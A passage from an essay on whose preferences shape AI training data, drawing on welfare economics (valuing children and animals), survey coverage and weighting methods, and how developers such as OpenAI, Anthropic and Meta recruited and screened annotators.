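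Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would delete choices for a different reason. By default, they respect whatever a person chooses. Roughly, tea counts as better for her than coffee only if she never picks coffee when she could have tea. If she picks tea from a printed menu but coffee when a waiter reads out the list, neither counts as better for her. An analyst can rank more options by deleting some of the conflicting choices, but has to justify treating those choices as suspect. One good justification is that the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, but nobody would infer that they value their lives less there than at home.

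Suppose that 30 of the 100 annotators read the jokes on phones that cut A off after its opening words, and that 24 of these chose B. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would delete all 30 comparisons, including the six in favour of A, because it excludes choices based on the conditions in which they were made, whichever joke was chosen. That leaves 49 for A and 21 for B, so A's share rises to 70 per cent. The rule would still keep choices made out of malice, because a sadist who has read both jokes understands his options.

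Where the evidence about conditions is weak, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the choices as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes without them. They are wary of keeping whatever a person chooses most often. An annotator who rushes through 2,000 comparisons and thinks carefully about 20 may be most reliable on the 20. They are also wary of keeping only consistent choices, because any choice is consistent if the analyst considers it alone.

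Harsanyi would go further and correct people's choices. He distinguished the manifest preferences that people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. On this view, a developer should estimate what the 30 phone users would have chosen if they had seen both jokes in full. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from standard rationality as mistakes and try to correct for them. These economists have to assume that inside each person is a rational agent with preferences they can recover. An annotator who has never thought about divorce jokes may have no such preference. The criticism applies less to deleting a comparison, because the developer then needs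 to know only what was on the screen.

Deleting suspect choices would exclude a person entirely if all of their choices were suspect. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Alzheimer's disease, and say that analysts might regard young children's decisions as inherently suspect. They would instead use proxies based on people who can decide competently but are otherwise similar, for instance in what they find pleasant or painful. This might work for an adult with a recent brain injury, who still resembles other adults in many ways, but it is hard to see who the competent counterpart of a two-year-old would be.

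### Pricing harm to beings who have no money

Economists can try to put a monetary value on a being's welfare even when they cannot rely on its choices. Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, begins with a one-year-old child, who has no income and so cannot pay to avoid a risk. Her parents' willingness to pay mainly reflects what her welfare is worth to them. Davidson also rejects giving the child the same value as an adult, because the values economists give adults depend on circumstances.

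The United States will spend up to about $13 million to prevent one death through measures such as safer roads. In poorer countries the figure is lower because there are cheaper ways to save lives. Suppose preventing a death costs €10 million in a rich country and €1 million in a poor one, and a company can spend €8 million to prevent either one death at its factory in the rich country or five at its factory in the poor one. Davidson says that, by the logic of welfare economics, the company should prevent the one death in the rich country. Workers there could then give workers in the poor country €5 million, which would save five lives there through clean water or health care. Davidson adds that in practice the workers in the poor country may not receive any money.

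For the child, Davidson replaces willingness to pay with willingness to accept, because she has a right not to be harmed and needs no money to be owed compensation. Since she cannot name a figure, the analyst works out what it would cost to improve her life, or reduce other risks to her, by enough to make up for the harm. This requires no comparison with anyone else's welfare, because the same child bears the harm and gets the improvement. Careful parents have usually taken the cheap precautions already, so the calculated value tends to be close to their own. In a home without a smoke alarm, a cheap improvement is still available, so the calculated value is lower. Davidson accepts this result and blames the child's circumstances, not the calculation.

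Davidson applies the same method to animals, and dismisses attempts to derive prices from experiments in which animals trade food for space. Suppose a new wind farm would kill 10 bats a year. Slowing the turbines at another wind farm would save 6 bats a year for £2,000 each, and painting its blades black would save 8 more for £5,000 each. The cheapest way to offset the 10 deaths is to save 6 bats by slowing the turbines and 4 by painting the blades. Because the last 4 cost £5,000 each to save, the analyst prices all 10 deaths at £5,000 each and adds £50,000 a year to the cost of the new wind farm. Davidson cites an actual estimate of about $13,000 per bat for habitat measures, and derives a value of more than $200,000 for a tiger from the cost of protecting the species.

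Davidson claims that the analyst need not know what it is like to be a bat. The claim is more secure for the child, because she gets the smoke alarm herself, while a bat that dies at one wind farm gains nothing from painted blades at another. For bats, the analyst has to assume that one animal's death is about as bad as another's. This is plausible, but it is still a comparison between individuals.

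Budolfson and colleagues, whose approach Davidson rejects, make such comparisons openly and across species. They convert an animal's loss into units of human welfare, then apply the price economists already put on those units. A common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. The conversion rate is an estimate of how much welfare a member of the species can have compared with a human, based on evidence such as the number of neurons in certain regions of its brain. Suppose each dead bat loses four good years, and a good year for a bat is worth a hundredth of a good year for a human. The 10 deaths then amount to a loss of 0.4 QALYs, and at £100,000 per QALY the analyst adds £40,000.

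These two invented totals are similar, but different discoveries would change them. If somebody found a way to save any number of bats for £500 each, Davidson's total would fall from £50,000 to £5,000, although death would be just as bad for the bats. If new research on bat brains cut the conversion rate to a thousandth, the total under Budolfson's method would fall to £4,000, whatever it cost to save a bat.

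Davidson objects to the conversion because economists developed this kind of analysis precisely to avoid comparing one individual's welfare with another's. The conversion therefore fits badly with the theory behind cost-benefit analysis, but it could still be right. Anyone who thinks a child's painful death is worse than a bat's has already made a comparison between species, and Budolfson and colleagues at least put a number on it that others can dispute.

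Neither method deals well with factory farming. Economists derive their prices for human life and health from small changes in risk. A driver may pay a little extra for a safer car, but that does not mean she would accept certain death for $13 million. A chicken in a shed with 19 birds to the square metre faces a certain and drastic loss, and Davidson doubts that any amount of money could buy her enough comforts to make up for it. An analyst could instead estimate what it would cost to compensate a free-range hen for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in the shed. If wind chimes and pecking blocks worth 2p would compensate her, multiplying by a thousand gives a loss of £20. But somebody still has to judge whether the wind chimes and pecking blocks are worth the risk to her. Davidson suspects that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for harms of this size.

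The Kaldor–Hicks test also does not require anyone to pay the compensation, which is a problem for bats killed by wind farms. Economists sometimes defend the test by saying that a richer society can help the losers later, for example through public services, but bats do not use public services. Zerbe prefers to drop the test and argues that nearly everyone tends to gain over a large enough collection of projects, but a bat killed at the first wind farm cannot gain from the others. A developer could offset the harm by saving other bats, but then, as Davidson acknowledges, there would be no need to put a price on the harm.

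### Counting beings through the people who care about them

This effort might be unnecessary if people already care about the beings in question. Most parents love their children and many people dislike cruelty to animals, so an AI system that learned from ordinary adults might learn to protect the rest.

Governments already regulate some products because people object to how the products harm children, foreigners or animals (Posner and Sunstein, 2020). Zerbe would treat such moral sentiments like any other good that people are willing to pay for. Amartya Sen's work gives this some support, since people sometimes pay for another's well-being out of commitment rather than for the satisfaction it gives them. Their payments can therefore provide some information about the other being's welfare.

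But a payment can carry some information and still be a poor measure. Dobes describes a leading textbook's advice that, when American factories cause acid rain in Canada, analysts should count what Americans would pay to reduce the rain and leave out the Canadians' own preferences. Under that rule, the damage to Canada would have no weight if no American would pay to reduce it.

Parents' concern for their children looks like a better case. In one study, mothers in Taiwan would pay about $57 to spare a child a cold, but only $37 to avoid one themselves. *Valuing Environmental Health Risk Reductions to Children* (2003), a paper by the economist Theodore Bergstrom for a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, examines how analysts can use such figures. Suppose a single mother would pay at most £100 for a project that prevents her child's cold, the child values it at £60, and it would cost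 the household £130. If the analyst adds the two values, the total is £160 and the project passes. But the mother, who controls the household's money, would be the equivalent of £30 worse off. Her £100 already includes her concern for the child, so adding the £60 counts the child twice.

With two parents, the right total depends on how they share money. If each would pay £60 and they run the household by agreement, the household's value is £60. If they bargain and disagree, Bergstrom would use the lower of their two answers. If they are divorced and no money passes between them, he would add their answers to get £120, and relatives with separate budgets would add more. The same cold can therefore count for twice as much after a divorce, or for nothing if the child has no one who would pay.

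A loving parent may be willing to pay for a project that leaves her child worse off. In Bergstrom's example, a mother spends one unit of her income on her child. A public project would improve the child's health but reduce the benefit he gets from her spending, so she would stop and keep the whole unit for herself. She would pay a third of a unit for the project, twice what it costs her, yet his well-being would fall from 1 to 4/9. She wants what he wants for himself, but she also cares about her own consumption. The numbers are contrived, but Bergstrom suggests that a very poor family might respond to a child's recovery by making him earn his own food.

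The warning about double counting does not carry over easily to preference data. Bergstrom leaves out the child's own valuation because the mother controls the money, not because her judgement covers everything that matters to the child. Annotators do not pay for the outputs they choose, so his reason would not justify a developer in ignoring children on the grounds that their parents had already spoken for them.

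Human concern also does not extend to many beings. Gabriel suspected that it weakens for people in the distant future. Davidson objects that willingness to pay depends on people's moral motives, whereas an animal's welfare does not depend on whether anyone cares about it. If a government vaccinates foxes against rabies only to protect people and their pets, the foxes also avoid a horrible disease, but the accounts leave out that benefit. The gap between an animal's welfare and people's concern for it matters more when their interests conflict. An annotator who weighs crowded hens against cheaper eggs counts the hens' suffering only as much as she cares about it.

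Every method arguably depends on human concern, since a government will price dead bats only if enough people want it to. Under Budolfson's method, that concern matters mainly when the government adopts the method. Afterwards, an ugly species counts for as much as a pretty one with the same capacity for welfare. Davidson's prices depend more on human concern. Saving another bat is cheap partly because people have done so little for bats. If people cared more about bats and took more of the easy measures, the price of a dead bat would rise.

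## How survey methodology defines and checks a population

Survey researchers have to decide whose answers they want before they interview anyone, and they have ways of checking whether they reached those people. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out the profession's disclosure rules.

### From a population to a published figure

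Suppose a government wants to know whether the public approves of a rule requiring chatbots to refuse to do schoolchildren's homework. The researchers first define the target population, meaning everyone they want the survey to describe. "The public" is too vague a definition, and under the code they must state the criteria they used, such as where people live, how old they are and whether they need internet access.

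They then choose a sampling frame, which is the list or channel they will draw people from. The sampling guidelines of the European Social Survey (2022), which compares attitudes across European countries, make national population registers the first choice. These usually cover nearly everyone and let researchers give each person the same chance of selection. Countries without a usable register can sample from a list of addresses or, failing that, send someone out to list the homes in an area.

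No frame matches its target population perfectly. A register may omit recent or illegal immigrants and still list people who have moved abroad. Such mismatches cause coverage error. The University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, in *Coverage error*, lists four kinds: people missing from the frame, people on it who are outside the target population, people with more than one entry, and single entries that stand for several people. Researchers must name the frame and, if they use a probability sample, describe any part of the target population that the frame does not cover.

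In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The alternative is to take volunteers, such as people who click on an advertisement. Researchers must declare which method they used because, according to the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, nobody can measure the bias in a volunteer sample.

Many of the people selected will not reply. For half of its latest UK sample, the European Social Survey (2026) sends an invitation to answer online, a reminder a week later, a paper questionnaire two weeks after that and then another reminder. Interviewers then make up to two visits to addresses that have not taken part. Even so, the Swiss part of the European Social Survey in 2018 obtained interviews with only 1,542 of the 2,976 eligible people selected, or 51.8 per cent. The survey's rules forbid interviewing someone else in place of a person who refuses,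 such as a husband who offers to answer instead of his wife. Researchers must disclose any payments and other methods they used to encourage people to take part. They must also report whether they removed anyone for answering too quickly or ticking the same box throughout, a kind of screening that AI developers also apply to annotators.

Finally, the researchers weight the answers, counting some people's more than others' to bring the sample closer to the population. They must describe each step and give the source of any population totals they used. If they did not weight the data, they must say so.

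### The coverage formula

Suppose the researchers interview only adults, and 52 per cent approve of the homework rule. Children make up 25 per cent of the population, and 40 per cent of them would approve if asked. The researchers would find majority approval among adults, but approval across the whole population would be 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 40, or 49 per cent.

The general formula is:

bias = share excluded × (mean of those included − mean of those excluded)

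Here, the bias is 0.25 × (52 − 40), or 3 percentage points. The formula holds because the full average is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. Excluding a group therefore causes little or no bias if the group is tiny or has the same average as everyone else.

Interviewing more adults would not reduce the 3-point bias. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 would cut the margin of error from about 3 points to about 1. The larger survey would be worse in one respect, because its margin of error would no longer include the correct figure.

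Researchers can often estimate the first part of the formula. In *Coverage Rates Definitions*, the US Census Bureau describes calculating a coverage rate by dividing a survey's estimate of a group's size by an independent estimate and multiplying by 100. If the survey estimate for young men in a region is 1.8 million and the independent estimate is 2 million, the coverage rate is 90. This suggests how many young men the survey missed, but it doesn't measure their opinions.

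The second part is harder because it depends on how people who gave no answer would have answered on average. Without any information about children's views, the researchers could say only that overall approval lies between 39 per cent, if no child approves, and 64 per cent, if every child does. Overall approval falls below half if fewer than 44 per cent of children approve.

The formula also assumes that the excluded people have an average value for whatever the survey measures. A survey of children's health could include babies by measuring their weight or hours of sleep. But babies have no view about homework, so to include them in an opinion poll on it, somebody would have to decide what to enter for them.

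### Why weighting cannot repair a zero chance

Weighting can correct for a low chance of selection if researchers know how low it was. Suppose they choose addresses at random and then interview one adult, also chosen at random, at each. If they choose her address, a woman who lives alone is certain to be selected, while a man who lives with three other adults has a one in four chance if they choose his. Without a correction, the survey would contain too many people who live alone. The European Social Survey therefore gives each person a design weight equal to 1 divided by their probability of selection, so the man's answer counts four times as much as the woman's.

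This works on average over many repetitions of a survey. Someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection would appear in about one survey in 10,000 and count as 10,000 people when she did, so on average she would contribute exactly one person's answer. No choice of weight can represent a person with no chance of selection, because he never appears in the survey. His design weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

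Correcting for unequal chances of selection makes the results less precise. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of 4, the European Social Survey's formula implies that the results are about as precise as those from 735 people with equal weights. This loss of precision is often worth accepting. Researchers sometimes deliberately give small groups a higher chance of selection so that they have enough members to study. For example, the US General Social Survey added 677 Hispanic, Black, Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander respondents to its 2024 data. It then created a new weight so that analysts could use all 3,986 respondents together, according to its *What's New in 2024*.

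An analyst who has interviewed only adults can still publish a figure for everyone. The simplest way is to multiply every adult's weight by four thirds, so that the weights add up to the whole population. The result is still 52 per cent, because scaling every weight equally does not change the average. The analyst has in effect assumed that 52 per cent of children approve.

A more careful analyst might use the youngest adults' answers to represent children. If 46 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 approve, the estimate becomes 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 46, or 50.5 per cent. This is closer to the truth, but still a majority. The analyst is now assuming that children have the same average view as people aged 18 to 24, which the survey cannot test because no child answered. That may be reasonable for a 17-year-old, but it is much less so for a seven-year-old.

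Researchers make a similar assumption when they weight for refusals, but they usually have better grounds for it because some people of the same age and from the same area did answer. They can also compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after the last reminder, which gives a hint about the people who never replied. This check doesn't work for people who were never on the list, since researchers can't send them reminders.

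A developer might try to fill the gap with a language model that simulates children's answers. AAPOR's code does not forbid this, but simulated children are not participants, and researchers must label their answers as AI-generated. The code also says that nobody should call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". The simulation would still depend on an assumption about what real children think, and somebody would have to ask real children to check it.

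### Whom the major surveys leave out

Four well-known surveys of public opinion aim to describe different populations. The European Social Survey and the US General Social Survey draw their respondents from households. The World Values Survey studies values in more than 120 countries, and Gallup's World Poll aims to represent 95 per cent of the world's adults.

| Survey | Minimum age | Where people must live | Language |
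|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey | 15 | A private dwelling | Any, in principle |
| World Values Survey | 18, or 16 in exceptional cases | Usually a private household, though national rules vary | Any, in principle |
| General Social Survey | 18 | A household in the United States | English or Spanish |
| Gallup World Poll | 15 | Outside institutions; civilians only | The major languages of each country |

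The European Social Survey (2024) keeps its usual target population for the current round, with no upper age limit and no nationality or citizenship requirement. Its sampling guidelines recommend defining a dwelling as a self-contained place with its own lockable front door. This definition excludes people in nursing homes, barracks and prisons, as well as students in college dormitories, though students who share a private flat can take part.

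Some figures on who is missed are available for the United States, though they are old. According to the General Social Survey's *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*, adults in households made up about 97.3 per cent of the resident population in 1985. This must mean the adult population, since children alone were far more than the remaining 2.7 per cent. If children are a quarter of all residents, 97.3 per cent of adults is only 73 per cent of everyone. A coverage figure can therefore look excellent because it is calculated only for adults.

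The losses also vary by age. In 1980, about 1 per cent of people aged 25 to 64 lived outside households, compared with 9.4 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, mostly in dormitories and military quarters, and 11.4 per cent of those aged 75 and over, mostly in nursing homes and long-term care. If the excluded people differed from the rest by 20 points on some question, the coverage formula would give a bias of about half a point for adults as a whole, which hardly matters, but 2.3 points for those aged 75 and over, which could be misleading.

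Surveys also exclude people by language. The General Social Survey interviewed only in English until 2006, which in the mid-1980s excluded about 2 per cent of adults living in households. Spanish speakers typically made up 60 to 65 per cent of those excluded, and the rest spoke about a dozen other languages. The European Social Survey admits speakers of any language, but guidelines for its sixth round required a translation only for languages that at least 5 per cent of a country spoke as a first language. In a country of 10 million, 400,000 people could share a first language and still receive no questionnaire in it. In 2018, the Swiss team limited its sample to people who spoke German, French or Italian.

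The World Values Survey leaves more to its national teams. It asks them to cover at least 95 per cent of the country's population and lets them leave out small regions for practical reasons. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that the survey omitted Jeju Island because less than 1 per cent of the population lived there. In the same wave, the Serbian team set out to describe adult citizens, while the Russian team included migrants and temporary residents but left out people in prisons, military settlements and hospitals. Comparing Serbia with Russia therefore means comparing populations that were defined differently.

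Under the General Social Survey's unusually clear rule, people who are too ill or impaired to answer belong to the target population if they live in a household, but not if they live in an institution. Suppose the 81-year-old driver from the earlier example were American and developed severe dementia. While he lived with his daughter, the survey could select him and would record a failed interview. If he then moved into a nursing home, he would leave the target population and his inability to answer would no longer lower the response rate, even if his condition and opinions had not changed.

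*The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* treats failing to include people and failing to get their answers as separate sources of error, but notes that the two are often connected in practice. For the father, the distinction mostly affects how the error is classified. Even if he lives at home, he could be selected but could not answer, so weighting cannot recover his views any more than it can recover a child's. A relative could answer for him, though perhaps not accurately. AAPOR's code allows for this, since its definition of participants includes children and people for whom a parent, guardian or other proxy supplies the information.

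### Choosing which population to declare

The homework survey's figure of 52 per cent has no coverage error if its researchers define the target population as adults, but it is 3 points out if they define it as everyone in the country. Researchers could therefore remove the error on paper by narrowing the definition, without interviewing any children. AAPOR's code offers some protection because it forbids claims about a wider population than the frame and methods can support, so the researchers could not honestly announce that most of the public approves. They must also state which population they chose to describe, but the code does not require them to justify that choice.

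Survey convention does not justify excluding people either. A 16-year-old in Vienna can take part in the European Social Survey but would not normally be eligible for the World Values Survey, and nothing about 16-year-olds explains the difference. Many of the other limits reflect cost and access. Translating a questionnaire for a small minority is expensive, and interviewing people in prison is difficult. These are fair reasons for a survey with a fixed budget to leave people out, but they do not show that those people should have no influence on how an AI system behaves.

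The coverage formula also applies to non-human populations. An inspector could list every henhouse in a country, draw a random sample of hens and estimate how many have broken bones. If the list left out small farms, the inspector could use the formula to calculate the resulting bias. This method can't be used for people who will be born in 2150, because nobody can list them.

The choice of population has to come from an argument about who should count, such as those in political philosophy and welfare economics. Under the all-affected principle, for example, children have a strong claim to a say on the homework rule because it affects them. A researcher who accepted that claim would have to include children in the declared target population and report that an adults-only frame misses a quarter of it.

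## How current data pipelines choose people

AI developers have often started with a website that can supply workers quickly and then decided which of those workers to keep, whereas survey researchers work in the opposite order.

### Hiring people who agree, or people who write well

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. It found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Applicants flagged sensitive passages, ranked several answers to the same request and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement with the researchers for both the flagging and the ranking.

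The researchers wanted a team that could spot offence to many kinds of people, but the law did not let them hire by demographic group, so they also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. The agreement test could work against that aim. Suppose an applicant belongs to a community that uses an old insult affectionately, and the researchers have flagged every use of the word. If 30 of 100 test passages use it that way, she can agree with the researchers on the other 70 and still miss the cutoff, because she knows more than they do about how people use the word.

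Even so, the contractors who passed agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so most disagreements never appeared in the data. The researchers described the team as mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and said they were not claiming that the contractors, OpenAI's customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

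In the same year, Anthropic chose not to filter its workers by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time when the researchers checked afterwards. OpenAI's cutoff would probably have removed many of these workers, although the two companies used different material. Coyne takes Anthropic's choice as a sign that it wanted its annotators to provide independent evidence rather than extend its own judgement.

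Anthropic still selected people, but by other means. It invited US workers with "master" status on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site. Spot checks had suggested that other workers, including those abroad, produced worse data, though the researchers did not study this systematically. They then looked at the 20 or so people who had supplied about 80 per cent of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated.

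The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well. This is plausible for a question about tax law, but less so for one about kindness, which a person can judge well in a language she writes badly. Selecting people by how well they write probably also favours those with more schooling, so it could shift the values in the data even though nobody compared anyone's values with the researchers'.

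### Wider samples

Several later projects looked for a more varied group. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, because the researchers wanted topics people disagree about.

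Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against about 1 per cent in PRISM. The February 2026 version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes it as the largest open-source multilingual preference dataset.

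OpenAI has also consulted the public on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise that followed. In that exercise, about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings.

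*PrivacyAlign* (2026) is smaller and more specialised. Its 599 annotators compared how an AI assistant handled private information about other people.

| Project | Where the behaviour comes from | Who could enter | Who was screened out | What is left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors ranking answers | Applicants through Upwork and Scale AI | People who often disagreed with the researchers | The backgrounds of contractors who skipped a survey that 19 answered |
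| Anthropic, 2022 | Workers chatting with a model and choosing between two replies | Mainly US "master" workers on Mechanical Turk, plus Upwork freelancers | People whose conversations seemed weak | How much worse the data from workers abroad really was |
| PRISM | People rating replies in live conversations | English speakers over 18 on Prolific | Under-18s and people without English | Whether any participant had a disability |
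| Community Alignment | People choosing one of four replies | Workers a labelling platform hired in five countries | People who failed quality checks | The platform's name, in the main text |
| *PrivacyAlign* | People comparing two replies | Graduates aged 21 or over on Prolific, fluent in English | People with short or imperfect records on the site | Why annotators needed a degree |
| OpenAI's consultation | People ranking four replies | People in 19 countries who could read English | People who could not read English | What the "other criteria" for entry were |

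A gap in the last column does not show that a project excluded anyone. Kirk and colleagues do not list disability among their background questions, but they also do not say that they turned disabled people away. Some of the 1,500 participants may well have had a mild cognitive impairment that nobody recorded.

The stated rules can be strict. *PrivacyAlign* required annotators to have at least 200 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent, so someone with exactly 200 submissions could have had no more than two rejected. The researchers who ran those earlier studies had in effect helped choose the annotators, for reasons that had nothing to do with privacy.

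The people whose secrets were at stake in the *PrivacyAlign* scenarios did not have to meet any of these conditions. A 19-year-old plumber can suffer when an assistant reveals his medical history to his employer, but he could not have been an annotator, even though the all-affected principle would give him a claim to a say. However, the project limited each annotator to six samples, which prevented a few prolific workers from dominating the data, as some had at Anthropic.

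OpenAI's consultation let people explain their choices in their own language but required them to read English. A woman in Mexico who uses a chatbot only in Spanish could not take part, although Mexico was one of the countries included. OpenAI acknowledged that the English requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias.

Some projects match their samples to a population, but only on a few characteristics. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though the samples were still somewhat skewed. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas so that Prolific's many European and North American workers would not dominate the sample. A 78-year-old in the British sample helps match the census on age, but she also takes paid studies online, which most people her age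 probably do not. The full sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Meta's researchers used two separate samples. For the first, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of five countries, and matched each national sample on age, gender, education and region. The second consisted of the annotators who produced the Community Alignment data, whom a labelling platform hired at $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. The researchers built a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, and deliberately avoided calling it representative. A model trained on the dataset learns from the hired annotators, not from YouGov's respondents.

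A sample can also stay in use long after it was collected. *PRISM-X* (2026) used the PRISM records to study personalised training, noting that few datasets have the features such work needs. The records include no one who turned 18 after December 2023, a group that grows each year.

### People who use the product

Developers can also learn from the people who use a finished system. Nobody recruits these people, but other factors still affect who ends up in the data. For InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 requests used to train the reward model, and contractors judged the answers. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' own networks.

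A customer may also want something the end user does not. InstructGPT's researchers gave the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. The contractors could not see where a request came from, so they could not tell whose purposes they were serving.

A person's chatbot ratings can be used for training only if she has an account, clicks on a rating, and has not refused to let the company train on her data. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in their twenties have an account, 2 per cent of those rate an answer in a given month, and 90 per cent of the raters allow training. Then 108 in every 10,000 people in their twenties contribute a rating. If the corresponding figures for people over 75 are 20, 1 and 50 per cent, only 10 in every 10,000 contribute. These modest differences multiply to give the younger group nearly 11 times as much influence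 per head.

A company's terms affect each step. They can set a minimum age or exclude whole countries. They can also allow training on users' data by default, which keeps everyone who never opens the settings page. Requiring users to opt in excludes nearly all of those people. Company records may still not show who was typing, as when a child uses her mother's account and is recorded as a 40-year-old woman.

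People's opinion of an answer can also affect whether they rate it. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 900 of them like it. If 1 in 100 of the satisfied readers rates it, and 1 in 5 of the others, the company receives 9 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. A survey researcher can send reminders to people who do not reply. A company could similarly ask a random selection of users for ratings, but it would still hear only from users. A daughter who asks about her father's driving can rate the answer, but her father, who might have to stop driving because of it, may never see it.

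Some evidence suggests that volunteers produce different results from recruits. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM, which recruited its participants, with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM. But Chatbot Arena's visitors more often asked for help with tasks such as coding, while PRISM's participants talked about controversial subjects. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the people from the effect of their questions.

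### From annotators to authors

Coyne cites early studies in which having a language model do the ranking, as in constitutional AI, performed about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. Developers who use this method choose who writes the principles rather than who does the ranking.

The people who write the principles have more power when the principles are specific. "Avoid harm" leaves nearly everything to whoever applies it, and Coyne thinks such instructions encode almost none of the designers' preferences. "Protect an older person's independence unless there is evidence of immediate danger" would favour the driving assessment over taking away the father's keys in every similar conversation, whatever the five annotators in the original example thought. A company can dilute the skew in a group of annotators by hiring more people, but a skewed principle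 affects every ranking the model uses it for.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, complain that the public has generally had no part in writing these principles. They describe a list for constitutional AI that drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and the work of AI laboratories. One principle tells the model to prefer the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The model must guess what would offend billions of people, without anyone having to ask them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one more participatory version, and it consulted only US citizens.

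They also read what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness, requested by 49 per cent, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. Those who wanted it disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to state unpopular views. The answers were brief and off-the-cuff, so a value that someone left out may still matter to them. But after an author writes "be truthful", somebody or something still has to choose between these readings.

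In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of constitutions and the Model Spec. They argue that unstructured text leaves a model to work out what the values in it mean, and that the results can be perverse. One of their examples is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The applicant in the earlier example who failed InstructGPT's agreement test would face the same problem again as a user.

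OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, public judgements went through several steps before they could change the Spec. Participants ranked answers, and OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same answers. Where the two rankings differed, a researcher or another model looked for a pattern and proposed a change to the text. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

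Participants agreed with the Ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. This is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI chose the requests and the Ranker had already trained on data about human preferences. It might have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned from people like them. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

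The internal reviewers had one good reason not to adopt every popular proposal, which was that participants judged each answer in isolation. OpenAI notes that they could, for example, rank erotic content without considering children's safety. Since the task did not require participants to consider children's interests, someone inside the company had to raise them. That protects children only as long as the reviewers remember them, and it leaves the decision with the company. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules highest in the Spec's hierarchy.

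Coyne also mentions inverse constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts written principles from annotators' choices. This returns some power from the constitution's authors to the annotators, but the developer again has to decide which annotators to recruit.

### What happens when the sample changes

Researchers can measure how much the choice of people matters by changing who supplies the data and keeping the rest of the method the same. Kirk and colleagues did this for the rankings of the 21 models in PRISM. They treated each person's ratings as contests between models, and ranked a model highly if it tended to beat other strong ones. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only participants in the United States. One of the Llama models fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa.

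Some of this movement may be chance. The order of the top ten varied a good deal even between random samples of 100 participants, and the regional groups were much smaller than the whole sample. The models are also long out of date, so the figures don't show how far today's rankings would move.

In a second experiment, the researchers imagined a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, as well as groups of 100 who were all male, all white or all at least 45. They let each group pick its favourite model and checked how highly the rest of the population had rated it. Larger groups tended to choose better. In the US sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

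A group of 100 white Americans tended to produce a higher average rating across the whole population than a representative group of 100, but left non-white people worse off. One likely reason is that white people made up most of the sample, so a model that pleased them raised the average even if others liked it less. A developer that judged its recruitment by average satisfaction could therefore see an improvement after dropping its minority annotators. No model could have pleased everyone, because participants who saw even the best choice made it their favourite only 45 per cent of the time.

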